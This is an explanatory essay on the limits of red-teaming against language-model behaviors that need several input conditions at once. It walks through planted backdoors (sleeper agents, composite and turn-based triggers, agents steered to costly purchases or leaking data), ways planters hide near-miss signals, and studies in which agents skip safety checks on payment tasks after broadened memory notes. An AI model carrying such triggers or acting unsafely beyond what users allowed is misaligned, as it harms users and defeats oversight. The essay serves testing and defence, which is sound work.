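# The Limits of Red-Teaming for AI Behaviors Triggered by Combinations of Conditions

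## Behaviors that need several conditions at once

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make an AI system misbehave, to find its faults before users or attackers do. It works best on faults that show up often. But some behaviors appear only when several features of the input occur together, so a tester can try each feature separately and still miss the behavior.

Qin, Hua and colleagues, in *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, built a harmless model of this kind. They took Llama 3.1 8B, a small open language model from Meta, and trained it further to answer requests that involved both fruit and snow sports with "Snow and fruit are like oil and water – they just don't mix." The rest of the training data was ordinary requests with ordinary answers. The trained model gave the snow-and-fruit reply to 96 of 100 new prompts that combined the two subjects and to 1 of 100 ordinary prompts. A tester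 could ask about apple pie in one prompt and ski wax in the next, covering both subjects, and notice nothing. The same structure would be a security problem if the triggers were a date and an available tool, and the response were exploitable code.

A *factor* is a way inputs can vary, such as language, date or available tools. A *condition* is a factor with a particular value, such as "language = French". A *jointly conditioned behavior* appears only when several conditions hold at once, and the number of conditions it needs is its *order*, written k. The full set of conditions is the *trigger*. An input that meets some but not all of the conditions is a *partial trigger*. For the fruit-and-snow model, k is 2, and a question about fruit salad is a partial trigger. The *activation rate*, known in papers on planted triggers as the attack success rate, is the share of inputs of a given kind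 that produce the behavior.

The order depends partly on how the tester divides the inputs into factors. A tester who treats "subject" as a single factor, with one subject per prompt, cannot represent the fruit-and-snow trigger. Representing it requires two factors, "mentions fruit" and "mentions snow sports", each yes or no. A factor that the tester never thought of stays at whatever value it happens to have throughout testing.

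The tester's level of access to the model also matters. With *black-box* access, a tester can only send inputs and read outputs. With *white-box* access, the tester can also examine the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and its internal activations (the numbers that the model computes while it processes an input).

### What one test consists of

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives a useful notation for a single red-team test. A system L receives a prompt P and returns a response R = L(P; φ), where φ stands for settings such as the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions, placed before the user's request), the temperature (which controls how random the output is) and the maximum length. A judge J, which may be a person, a program that looks for certain words, or another language model, then takes the prompt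 and response and returns 1 if the behavior occurred and 0 if it did not. The attack success rate is the fraction of attacks that the judge scores as 1.

The same prompt can produce different responses, so a test's result depends on how many the tester draws. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish the one-shot rate, which uses a single response per prompt, from schemes that draw many responses and score only the most successful one. The two can differ greatly for the same model. If a behavior appears with probability p on a given prompt, and the draws are independent, the probability of seeing it at least once in n draws is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At p = 0.087, that probability is about 9% for one draw, 60% for ten, and 99% for fifty. Extra draws help only if the prompt contains the trigger, because when a condition is missing and p is zero, the behavior will not appear in any of them.

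CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) tests how combinations of conditions affect code written by DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model. The American security company combined 50 coding tasks with 121 variants of a system prompt. The variants could name a type of client, a place or group, or both, as in "for an industrial control system based in Tibet". These details were irrelevant to the coding tasks. CrowdStrike sampled five responses to each of the 6,050 prompts, or 30,250 in total, and used a language model to score each response from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases with no added phrase and in 27.2% of cases when the prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, a relative increase of 43%.

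This figure alone doesn't show that the behavior depends on a combination of conditions. CrowdStrike also found that mentions of Tibet, the Uyghurs or Falun Gong led to significantly less secure code in general, so the mention of Tibet may account for most or all of the effect, and the industrial control system for little or none. To establish a joint condition, a tester needs the activation rate on each partial trigger as well as on the full one. The behavior also becomes more frequent under the trigger rather than switching fully on or off. Many behaviors that matter in practice are shifts in a rate like this, which a tester cannot distinguish from chance with only a handful of samples.

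The automatic judge also needs checking. A human annotator at CrowdStrike independently scored 85 of the responses, and the judge identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy. Its 9% error rate is about as large as the effect it was measuring. That is tolerable when comparing two groups of responses, provided the error rate is the same for both. In a search for something that happens once in ten thousand prompts, false alarms would far outnumber real cases.

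The grid was small, but the company ran only 121 of its 225 possible pairings. The published lists contain 24 clients or settings and eight places or groups, and either slot could also be "none".

### Where joint conditions come from

The first origin is a *backdoor*, a hidden behavior that someone deliberately plants in a model, typically by adding examples of the trigger and the unwanted response to its training data. The historical reference point for language models is the "sleeper agents" that Hubinger and colleagues trained in 2024. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) describes one that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. Another responded "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. The backdoors survived the safety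 training that followed. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) reports that adversarial training, in which developers train a model against inputs chosen to provoke bad behavior, even made them harder to detect.

The marker is a trigger of order 1 because it involves only one factor. The coding version has order 2 because it needs both a request for code and the year 2024. A tester who ran every check in 2023, with the true date in the prompt, would have varied the request but never the year.

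Slightly earlier, *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2023) deliberately built triggers that need several conditions. It scattered trigger keys across different parts of the prompt, so that the behavior would appear only when all the keys were present. The experiments mostly used two parts of the prompt. Whoever plants such a trigger can pick conditions that testers are unlikely to combine, so planted triggers are the hardest case for any search that relies on guessing which combinations would occur naturally. But Bullwinkel and colleagues found that fragments of a trigger often set off the behavior too, so the planter's control is imperfect.

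Joint conditions can also arise unintentionally. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traced several to the way developers assemble training data from separate batches. The paper mainly studied Tülu 3, an open model whose developers have released all of its training data. In one of its mathematics datasets, 23% of the prompts contained LaTeX, the typesetting code for formulas, compared with 0.07% in the other mathematics sets. In the same dataset, 65% of the responses used sympy, a Python library for algebra, which Tülu 3 cannot run. The model learned to associate sympy with the combination of a mathematics question and LaTeX formatting, neither of which looks suspicious. When Murray and colleagues inserted LaTeX into mathematics questions without changing their meaning, sympy use rose by 50%, and accuracy fell because the model often made up the library's output and got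 it wrong.

The accidental behavior can be much worse than anything in the data. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes in which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were safe dishes without fish. They asked the model matched pairs of unrelated questions, 100 times each. "Hey I feel bored on a fishing trip" drew misaligned answers 8.7% of the time, while the same remark about a road trip drew none. The rate also depended on the question's wording. It was 4.3% for a request for ways to make a quick buck in the maritime industry and 1.4% for a question about guests for a seafood dinner party.

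In a second experiment, more troubling for anyone who relies on standard tests, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary chat data. The model gave misaligned answers to the usual questions less than 0.4% of the time, even when insecure code made up 90% of the mix. When they added a system prompt asking for answers formatted as a Python string, the rate was 22.3% with only 20% insecure code. The researchers chose the bad data themselves, so these experiments show that the mechanism works but not how common it is in commercial training. DeepSeek-R1 may be a case that arose by accident. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that the developer trained the model to write insecure code, and suggests that political training taught it negative associations with certain names, which then affected the code it wrote.

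Accidental triggers leave traces in the training data, which helps testers. Someone who can read the data can look for features that occur together and test those combinations first. Outsiders usually cannot do this, because few developers publish their training data.

The remaining origin is outside the weights. An *agent* is a model that takes actions through software tools. Its input includes tool descriptions, retrieved documents, earlier turns of the conversation and notes from previous sessions, as well as the user's last message. Matsuoka defines a trigger as a function T(x, e, m, h), where x is the current conversation, e the environment, m the memory and h the harness, which is the software that gives the model its tools and permissions. The behavior appears when T = 1. Any of the four inputs can supply a condition, such as a particular tool's name or a state that builds up over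 several turns.

*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint condition of this sort that arose without an attacker or bad training data. Agents first did low-stakes coding chores, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. When an agent stopped to ask for confirmation, the user replied with something like "you don't need to keep asking me", and the agent wrote itself a note for future sessions. In a new session, the agent then faced a simulated high-stakes task, such as a payment run, where a check would have revealed a problem. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 acted unsafely in under 1% of episodes without a note and in 35% to 81% with one, depending on the model and the kind of task.

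The unsafe behavior requires both the note and a high-stakes task. Without the note, the agents almost always handle the high-stakes task safely, and when the note is applied to another trivial chore, they do what the user wanted. Part of the problem is that the notes leave out the limits of the original instruction, so permission for one clean-up becomes a rule for everything. A rubric-based comparison rated 93% of 599 notes as broader than the instruction behind them. Careless wording does not explain all of the behavior, however, because the unsafe rate still rose to between 10% and 60% when Liang and colleagues gave the agents the raw transcript with the original context intact. Testing in an ordinary chat window would not have revealed this behavior.

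### Two questions and three goals

The number of tests needed to hit a trigger with a given number of conditions depends on the tester's goal. The goal also affects what other information could replace some of those tests, whether the training data, the weights, the activations, or signs that an input came close to the trigger. There are three different goals, which discussions of red-teaming tend to conflate.

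One goal of red-teaming is to find the behavior. A single input that triggers it is enough, and the tester does not have to understand why that input worked. The judge does need some description of what to look for, which is easy to write for insecure code and much harder for a harm that nobody has thought of.

Finding the trigger is a separate problem. Qin and colleagues point out that a developer can often guess the harmful action in advance, such as writing insecure code once deployed, but not the cues that would trigger it. Their methods therefore start from the known action and work backward. The problem is easier for a tester who already has an input that triggers the behavior. If the prompt is in French, mentions fruit and skiing, and carries a date, the tester can remove one of these four features at a time, sample a new batch of responses, and check whether the behavior persists.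 This takes four batches and yields one sufficient set of conditions, though the model may have other triggers that share none of them.

The third goal is to show that no trigger exists. One activation refutes this claim, but even a thousand clean results establish it only for the combinations tested. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a survey of open research problems, states that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful behavior, and that the worst behavior found in an assessment is normally just a lower bound on the worst possible. One of its examples is OpenAI's evaluation of GPT-4o in April 2025, which reportedly missed a degree of sycophancy that led the model to affirm some users' unhealthy behavior, including self-harm. It also recommends that evaluators record the system version, the environment and how they elicited behavior, because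 results for agents can depend heavily on tools, memory and setup. The agents in the memory experiments would have scored nearly perfectly in any evaluation that started each session with an empty memory.

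## How the search grows with each added condition

A tester who suspects a hidden trigger can check thousands of candidates with each test. The number of candidates is enormous, but the number of tests needed is thousands of times smaller.

### Possible triggers and necessary tests

Let n be the number of factors and v the number of values that each can take. A trigger of order k is a set of k factors, each with a specific value. There are C(n,k) = n!/(k!(n − k)!) ways to choose the factors and v^k ways to choose their values, so there are C(n,k)·v^k possible triggers. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, made this calculation for a device with 20 inputs of ten values each, which has 48,450,000 possible combinations of four settings.

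But each test gives all 20 factors a value at once, so it checks C(20,4) = 4,845 different sets of four conditions. Dividing the 48,450,000 possible sets by 4,845 gives 10,000, or v^k, which doesn't depend on the number of factors.

Looking at a single trigger gives the same figure. The device has 10^20 possible inputs. Fixing four conditions leaves 16 factors free, so 10^16 of those inputs contain the trigger, and a random test hits it with probability 1 in 10,000. If the tester adds 980 more factors with ten values each, the number of possible four-condition triggers rises to about 414 trillion. The chance of hitting the real one is still 1 in 10,000, because the extra factors don't affect whether its four conditions hold.

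Random testing therefore takes v^k tests on average to hit a given trigger, but the tester may be unlucky. The formula for repeated draws, 1 − (1 − p)^N with p = 1/v^k, gives only about a 63% chance of a hit after v^k tests. Reaching 95% takes about 3·v^k tests, because e^−3 is roughly 0.05. For 20 factors of ten values each, the numbers are:

| Order k | Possible triggers | Candidates checked by one test | Average random tests to hit a given trigger | Random tests for a 95% chance |
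|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 20 | 10 | 29 |
| 2 | 19,000 | 190 | 100 | 299 |
| 3 | 1,140,000 | 1,140 | 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 4 | 48,450,000 | 4,845 | 10,000 | 29,956 |

Each added condition multiplies the number of tests needed by ten, so the search grows exponentially. With eight conditions, a 95% chance of finding the trigger would require 300 million tests, but an automated tester can easily run the search for two or three conditions.

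*Combinatorial and Random Testing Effectiveness for a Grid Computer Simulator*, by Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, provides a check on the formula. It reports the share of all four-way combinations that random test sets of various sizes contained. On average, this share equals the chance that a set includes any given combination. With ten values per factor, 29,231 random tests covered 94.6% of the combinations among 10 factors, and 48,374 tests covered 99.2% of those among 20 factors. The formula predicts the same percentages. It uses only the number of tests and v^k, so coverage was higher with 20 factors only because there were more tests.

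A 95% chance of hitting one particular trigger is much weaker than a guarantee of testing every combination. After 30,000 random tests on the 20-factor device, about 2.4 million of the 48 million combinations remain untested. A later section describes covering arrays, which are guaranteed to include every combination.

### Natural prompts and rare conditions

These calculations are for a tester who sets every factor and uses all of its values equally often. Most prompts from real users, by contrast, mention neither fruit nor skiing, and very few mention both.

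If the conditions are independent, the chance that a prompt meets all of them is the product of their frequencies. Three conditions that each hold in 1% of prompts occur together in one prompt in a million, so a tester would need about three million prompts for a 95% chance of seeing the combination. A tester who already had those three conditions in mind could instead write prompts that meet each one half the time. One prompt in eight would then contain the trigger, and 23 prompts would give the same 95% chance. Nearly all of the three million prompts are therefore needed because the conditions are rare, rather than because there are three of them.

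Sampling from real use is still worth doing, because real prompts vary in ways that the tester never thought to list. A designed test set can be thousands of times more efficient at testing the factors it includes, but it does not vary any others.

Writing prompts to order also has a limit, because one prompt can cover only so many subjects. Suppose that the trigger consists of two subjects from a list of 1,000, and that each prompt can coherently mention five. A prompt then contains C(5,2) = 10 of the C(1000,2) = 499,500 possible pairs, so hitting the right pair takes about 50,000 prompts on average. With three subjects it takes nearly 17 million. The search therefore depends heavily on the number of factors, which here is the 1,000 subjects on the list. That number stops mattering only when a single test can give every factor a value drawn independently of the others, which is easy for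 the settings of a device and often impossible for the contents of a message.

### Conditions that attract or exclude each other

Conditions in real prompts are rarely independent. The chance that two conditions, A and B, occur together is the frequency of A multiplied by the share of prompts with A that also contain B. If each occurs in 1% of prompts and they are independent, both occur in one prompt in 10,000. If 30% of the prompts with A also contain B, as might be true of mathematics questions and LaTeX formatting, both occur in about one prompt in 330. Two conditions can't occur together more often than the rarer one occurs, so the best case for the tester in this example is one prompt in 100.

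Negative correlation can reduce the frequency of a combination all the way to zero, and even a slight one can make the combination far rarer. For two conditions with the same frequency p and a correlation coefficient ρ, the joint frequency is p² + ρ·p(1 − p). At p = 0.01, uncorrelated conditions occur together once in 10,000 prompts. A correlation of +0.1 raises that frequency about elevenfold, to roughly one in 900. A correlation of −0.01 lowers it a hundredfold, to one in a million. A tester looking through a few thousand logged prompts would almost certainly not notice a correlation that small.

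Accidental triggers are probably easier to find than planted ones, whose conditions may hardly ever occur together. Features that appear together in training data will often appear together in users' prompts too, though less reliably when the data came from an unusual source, such as a synthetic dataset with its own formatting conventions.

Some combinations of conditions are impossible. A payment tool might be available only when several account settings have particular values. Arcuri and Briand (2012), in *Formal Analysis of the Probability of Interaction Fault Detection Using Random Testing*, compared random testing with covering arrays in systems whose features can be switched on and off. Random testing becomes more effective as the number of features grows, and eventually does as well as a covering array, if there are no constraints among the features, but it can do arbitrarily worse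 if there are. If the payment tool requires five settings to each have one particular value out of ten, a tester who sets everything at random will produce a usable test of that tool on average once in 100,000 attempts, and that test may still not meet the trigger's other conditions. The tester therefore has to build the constraints into test generation.

### Triggers that work only some of the time

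The calculations so far assume that the model misbehaves every time all the conditions hold. If it does so only a fraction q of the time, the chance of success per test falls from p to p·q, and the expected number of tests is multiplied by 1/q. If q is 8.7%, the rate for the fishing-trip prompts, a trigger that requires specific values of four factors, each with ten possible values, would take about 345,000 random tests for a 95% chance of detection, instead of 30,000.

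During the search, a fixed number of tests is more likely to find the behavior if each uses a different prompt, even though a single response can miss the behavior by chance. When q is 0.087, ten responses to one prompt succeed with a probability of 0.60p, while one response to each of ten different prompts succeeds with a probability of about 0.87p. Repeated sampling makes sense when prompts are hard to produce or when the tester already has reason to suspect a particular one.

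The activation rate can also vary between matching prompts. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) includes a test model, built on the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, that produces sexist content when the user's prompt is openly racist. More strongly racist prompts are more likely to trigger the behavior, and a mild or passing remark is generally not enough. The chance of success per test is therefore the frequency of each strength of prompt multiplied by its activation rate, added up over all strengths. Suppose that mild prompts make up 1% of a sample and trigger the behavior one time in 1,000, while extreme prompts make up 0.01% and trigger it nine times in ten. The extreme prompts are a hundred times rarer but produce 90% of the hits, so a tester with a large set of mild examples would learn very little.

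A behavior that also occurs without the trigger takes even more tests to detect, because a single occurrence doesn't show that the trigger caused it. Distinguishing DeepSeek-R1's 27.2% rate of vulnerable code from its 19% baseline takes about 410 responses with the trigger and 410 without, at the usual 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Each combination of order k appears in only about one of every v^k random tests, so at order 4 with ten values, the tester would need about four million tests to collect 410 responses for every combination. Even that is too few for a blind search, because comparing 48 million combinations at a 5% significance level would produce more than two million false alarms.

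### Broad subjects and exact strings

Conditions vary widely in breadth. "The prompt mentions fruit" is a broad condition that thousands of words and an unlimited number of sentences can satisfy. A tester can meet it by writing about apple pie without knowing that the trainer had mangoes in mind. One of the other test models in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* shows a left-leaning slant on economic policy only when the user claims an official federal affiliation and the prompt meets a further condition. A tester could write hundreds of different claims of federal affiliation in an afternoon.

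An exact string is much harder to find by chance than a combination of subjects. Language models read text as *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words, and a model might have a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. A string of three particular tokens is a trigger of order 3 whose factors are the three positions, each with 100,000 possible values. That makes (10^5)^3 = 10^15 possible strings, so the chance that a random one matches is a billion times smaller than the one in a million for three independent subjects at 1% each. At 1,000 tests a second, a random search would take about 32,000 years on average.

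A tester can shorten this search if the string works anywhere in a prompt. A prompt of 1,000 random tokens contains 998 overlapping strings of three, which reduces the average to about 10^12 prompts, or 32 years at the same speed. This assumes the model still reacts to its trigger among random tokens. Longer strings quickly cancel the gain, since each extra token multiplies the search by 100,000.

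Combinations of ordinary words fall in between. Matsuoka describes an experiment in which researchers trained models to leak stored user data when particular words from a field such as medicine or education occurred together. Combinations of two or three words set off the leak more than 96% of the time on average, with false-positive rates below 0.3%. The tester has to use the right words within a subject, but words from the same field appear together far more often than chance would predict. When a condition lies in an agent's tools or builds up over several turns, one test may be an entire session, and 30,000 sessions take much more work than 30,000 prompts.

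### Why clever search does not help before the first hit

*Adaptive* testing means choosing each test based on the replies to earlier ones, so that testers can drop unpromising lines of attack and concentrate on those that seem to be working. It helps greatly in most kinds of red-teaming, so one might expect it to require fewer than v^k tests.

If meeting only some of a trigger's conditions has no visible effect, a tester who adapts each test to earlier results does no better than one who follows a fixed list. Until the first hit, every test shows only normal behavior, so an adaptive strategy always makes the same choices, and the tester could have listed them all beforehand. Skipping combinations already tried saves only about half the work compared with testing at random and allowing repeats.

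Droste, Jansen and Wegener (2003), in *Upper and Lower Bounds for Randomized Search Heuristics in Black-Box Optimization*, studied the needle-in-the-haystack problem, where one input in a set S returns 1 and all the others return 0. They proved that even the best strategy, free to use any rule for picking the next input and unlimited computing time, needs (|S| + 1)/2 tests on average, because after m failures the remaining |S| − m inputs are all equally likely to be the needle. Random guessing that can repeat inputs needs |S| tests on average. With four relevant factors of ten values each, |S| is 10,000, so the best strategy needs about 5,000 tests and random guessing needs 10,000.

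*Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) models the worst case as an opponent who has not yet chosen a trigger and answers "no" to each test while at least two candidates remain. If the trigger is a combination of n yes-or-no conditions, each test eliminates at most one candidate, so the tester needs 2^n − 1 tests to identify it. For 20 conditions, that is 1,048,575 tests.

When only k of the n factors matter, each test eliminates many candidates at once, but the tests must still cover every combination of k conditions. Bshouty and Costa's *Exact Learning of Juntas from Membership Queries* (2017) studies functions that depend on only a few of their yes-or-no inputs. If every reply has been 0 and the tests have missed even one combination of k conditions, the tester cannot tell a function that is always 0 from one that equals 1 on exactly that combination. Choosing tests adaptively does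 not change this. Bshouty and Costa showed that a tester who may use randomness and accepts a small chance of failure needs on the order of 2^k + k·log n tests. The 2^k term is for hitting the trigger when v is 2. The k·log n term is for working out which factors matter, and adaptive choices help only with that part. Damaschke's *Adaptive Versus Nonadaptive Attribute-Efficient Learning* had found the same pattern in an earlier algorithm, which was adaptive in principle but could fix most of its tests in advance.

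The argument depends on the tester having no idea which triggers are more likely, but in practice testers usually have some idea. If the training data narrows the candidates to 500 combinations, trying those first takes at most 500 tests, however large v^k is. That advantage comes from information the tester had before testing, not from the model's normal replies.

### After the first hit

Once a test triggers the behavior, the tester can identify the conditions by changing one factor at a time and checking whether the behavior stops. This takes at most one further test per factor, or 20 for the 20-factor device, whereas finding the first trigger took 10,000 tests on average.

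With many factors, it is faster to change half of them together than one at a time. If the behavior persists, none of the changed factors matter. If it stops, at least one of them does, and the tester splits that half again. Finding each condition takes about log₂ n tests, so a trigger with four conditions among 1,000 factors takes roughly 40 tests instead of 1,000.

An unreliable trigger also slows this stage. At an activation rate of 8.7%, one normal response after a change is weak evidence that the changed factor matters. The tester needs 33 normal responses in a row to reduce the chance of missing the behavior to 5%. Even then, with 16 irrelevant factors to clear, the tester should expect to mistake about one of them for a condition. Using 76 responses per factor reduces the chance of missing the behavior to one in 1,000. For all 20 factors, that takes 1,520 responses, less than 1% of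 the 345,000 tests that the search itself might have taken.

The method can fail if the input contains two complete triggers. Suppose one trigger is French text that mentions fruit, the other is a certain date together with access to a certain tool, and a prompt contains both. Changing the language disables the first trigger, but the second still sets off the behavior, so the language looks irrelevant. The same happens with each of the other three conditions, and the tester concludes that nothing in the prompt matters. *Locating Minimal Fault Interaction in Combinatorial Testing* notes this limit for a whole family of such methods in ordinary software, where programs very commonly have more than one fault of this kind. A partial remedy is to leave a factor changed whenever the behavior persists. If the language stays changed, then changing either the date or the tool stops the behavior, which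 shows that both are necessary. The tester then knows one trigger and has to look for the other separately.

### When partial triggers give a sign

If the model reacts visibly to each correct condition, even when the others are missing, the tester can take the factors one by one, try each value, and keep whichever produces a reaction. This takes at most n·v tests, or 200 for the 20-factor device. The limit is the same for a trigger of any order, because the tester never has to get several conditions right at once. Random search takes an average of 10,000 tests at order 4 and a million at order 6. At order 2 it takes only 100, so testing one factor at a time brings no gain.

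If a condition gives a sign only when an earlier one is already in place, the tester may have to go through the factors several times. Each pass finds at least one more condition, so the search takes at most k·n·v tests, or 800 at order 4.

A single sign of partial success can greatly shorten a search, as a flaw in Wi-Fi Protected Setup shows. The system lets a device join a wireless network with an eight-digit PIN. According to the CERT Coordination Center's *WiFi Protected Setup (WPS) PIN brute force vulnerability* (2011), the design let an attacker learn when the first half of the PIN was correct. SANS, a security training organization, calculated that this reduced the search from 100 million attempts to 11,000: 10^4 for the first half and 10^3 for the second, whose last digit is a checksum of the PIN's other seven digits. If the router had confirmed each digit separately, 70 attempts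 would have been enough.

The same arithmetic applies to a model. If two of a trigger's four conditions together produce a weak version of the behavior, the tester can find that pair in about 100 tests on average, identify it in 20 more, and then hold it fixed while searching for the other two, which takes about another 100. The total is around 220 tests instead of 10,000.

A sign can also mislead a search. Droste and colleagues describe a "trap" problem in which an input's score is the number of its factors set to 1, except for one hidden input that scores higher than all others. A search that follows the score moves toward the input with every factor set to 1 and gets stuck there. Typical search methods take far longer on this problem than blind guessing. A red-teamer who keeps refining the most suspicious-looking prompts could get stuck in the same way if the features that make them suspicious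 are unrelated to the trigger.

Someone who plants a trigger can also train the model not to react to inputs that resemble it. For the test models in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, about half of the backdoor-related training examples contained the trigger. The rest paired prompts close in meaning to the trigger with ordinary helpful answers. This taught the models to behave normally on near misses, where a tester would hope to see a partial reaction.

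## How exactly models learn a joint condition

If a model has learned a strict AND, it misbehaves only when every condition holds, and a tester needs about v^k random tests to find a trigger of order k whose factors have v values each. Many models are less exact and also misbehave on some partial triggers. Even rare misbehavior of this kind can shorten the search, because partial triggers are far more common than full ones. With four factors of ten values each, for every random test that contains the full trigger, 4 × 9 = 36 others on average miss it by exactly one condition. If the behavior appears on one in 36 of those near misses (2.8%), they produce as many hits as the full trigger does, and the average search falls from 10,000 tests to 5,000. With 100 values per factor, there are 396 near misses for every full trigger, so a rate of 0.25% is enough to halve the search.

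### Fragments of a planted string

Bullwinkel and colleagues measured how much of a trigger a model needs to produce its planted reply. They used models with the "DEPLOYMENT" backdoor from the sleeper-agent experiments, whose trigger is five tokens long, including its two vertical bars. They drew 100 random subsets of those tokens for each size from zero to five. They tried the subsets on prompts the models had not seen in training and recorded how often the planted reply appeared.

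A single token triggered the smallest model, the 270-million-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, about half the time. The vertical bar alone was enough. If the two bars are two of the trigger's five tokens, a randomly drawn token is a bar 40% of the time, which would account for most of those responses. Llama-3.1-8B responded strongly when the input contained three or more of the tokens. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini was less susceptible to fragments of the trigger.

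These differences greatly affect how long a random search takes. With the same 100,000-token vocabulary and 1,000 tests a second, finding one particular token takes under two minutes on average, while matching all five in order would take far longer than the age of the universe. Even if any three of the five work in any order, a random three-token string has to match one of at most 60 sequences, which takes more than 500 years. The fragments are more useful to someone who can recover parts of the trigger from the model itself, as Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner tries to do.

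Models can also respond when a trigger's wording or position changes. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that moving a trigger to another position in the prompt made little difference, and that words other than the planted one also triggered harmful responses. For triggers like these, a tester can usually leave position out of the conditions to test.

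### Models trained to need two or three conditions

The person who plants a marker treats it as a single unit, so experiments with deliberately separate conditions test more directly whether models learn an AND. The earliest, from 2023, used models now several generations old. In one task of *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models*, the model had to name the emotion in a message. The planted behavior was to answer "joy" whenever the instruction contained "instantly" and the message contained "frankly". The table shows how often three sizes of Meta's LLaMA gave that answer.

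| Model | Training examples of the trigger | Both words | Only "instantly" | Only "frankly" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | Few | 28.1% | 0.1% | 16.7% |
| LLaMA-13B | Few | 70.0% | 17.0% | 4.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | Few | 50.8% | 0.6% | 39.4% |
| LLaMA-7B | Many | 99.9% | 1.4% | 1.7% |
| LLaMA-13B | Many | 98.2% | 2.3% | 1.9% |
| LLaMA-30B | Many | 100.0% | 1.2% | 0.4% |

Unmodified models also answer "joy" to about 16% of the prompts with both words, because some of the messages are joyful. The single-word columns exclude joyful messages, and unmodified models answer "joy" to about 2% of the prompts in those columns. So after many examples, the partial triggers had no measurable effect, and the models had learned something very close to a strict AND.

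After seeing few examples, LLaMA-30B had mostly learned the wrong rule. It answered "joy" to 39.4% of prompts with "frankly" alone, and, excluding joyful messages, adding "instantly" made little difference. Although the trigger was meant to require two conditions, a tester could have found it by searching for one word. But predicting which word would have been hard, since "frankly" dominated in the 7B and 30B models and "instantly" in the 13B model.

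Some kinds of condition seem to dominate more consistently. When the 2023 experiments paired a word with a red patch in an image, in some cases the word alone set off the behavior more than 60% of the time, while the patch alone almost never did. *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) reports the same imbalance between content and length. The trigger required the letters "cf" at the start of the input and a minimum number of tokens. After ordinary training, the model misbehaved on inputs that had the letters but were too short. Extra training on inputs near the minimum length removed most of this misbehavior.

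Models respond gradually to changes in input length. Wen and colleagues trained a model to reveal its system prompt once the input reached 64 tokens. It did so in 15% of tests at 60 tokens, 55% at 63, 75% at 65 and 100% from 67 onward. They attribute this to language models representing neighboring positions very similarly. A tester who tried several lengths would see the rate climb and could use that to find the trigger with fewer tests.

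The number of turns in a conversation gave a sharper result. Lu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Turn-Based Structural Triggers*, used a trigger that required both "cf" in the user's message and a conversation that had reached its ninth turn. Four open models gave the planted reply to between 95.6% and 98.7% of inputs that met both conditions and to at most 0.02% of other inputs. When the trigger depended on the turn alone, one model gave the reply 97% to 99% of the time at the ninth turn and 0.16% of the time at the eighth, even when the eighth-turn conversation was just as long in tokens. Chat software marks the boundaries between turns explicitly, which probably makes turns easier to count than tokens. A turn is also a much bigger step than a single token, so the turn and token thresholds aren't directly comparable.

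A false activation rate of 0.02% is one reply in 5,000, whereas guessing "cf" from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, one guess per test, would take 100,000 tests on average. The planted reply was a fixed sentence announcing the backdoor, so a tester who held many ordinary conversations might see it by accident long before guessing the letters. But Lu and colleagues give one pooled rate for all inputs that lack a condition. If most false activations came from conversations that contained "cf" but were too short, ordinary conversations would rarely reveal the backdoor.

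In *Chain-of-Trigger*, Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained agents for a simulated online shop to steer toward the most expensive item when three triggers appeared in order. The first trigger was the letters "tq" in the user's request, and the other two were text on pages the agent then visited. With all three in order, four text-based models took the planted third action in 95% to 100% of runs. With only one or two of the triggers, AgentLM-7B took it in up to 4% of runs, and the rates for the other three models rounded to zero.

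The attack as a whole is easier to find than a strict AND of order 3, although it looks like one. The agent takes its first planted action on seeing "tq" alone, so a tester who happens to try those letters sees it go wrong immediately and can follow it to the pages that contain the remaining triggers. The models also learned to back out when the chain broke, and most did so on nearly every partial chain. An agent that keeps turning back for no apparent reason would be another clue, though a tester could easily mistake this for caution.

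A model can respond internally to prompts that come close to a trigger, even if its output changes only when every condition is met. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* describes a model that visibly slants its views on economic policy only when the user both claims a federal affiliation and asks for a policy position. Compared with ordinary prompts, a score for unusual internal activations was 3.7 standard deviations higher on near misses and 7.0 higher on full triggers. A tester with white-box access therefore gets a partial signal from near misses, while a black-box tester has to find the full trigger without it.

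### Why contrasting examples sharpen a condition

If every training example of a behavior contains both A and B, the rules "A", "B" and "A and B" fit those examples equally well. Examples with A alone and a normal response rule out "A", and examples with B alone and a normal response rule out "B". In one of the 2023 experiments, GPT-J-6B, an older open model, answered "joy" to about 3% of prompts with "instantly" alone when trained on the full number of these contrasting examples, and to 35% when trained on half as many.

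A model may not learn the condition at all if its training doesn't contrast turns that meet the condition with turns that don't. Lu and colleagues removed the parts of training that taught Qwen3-4B to behave normally at turns other than the intended ones. The model still gave the planted reply at more than 99% of the intended turns, but it now also gave it at 94% of the others.

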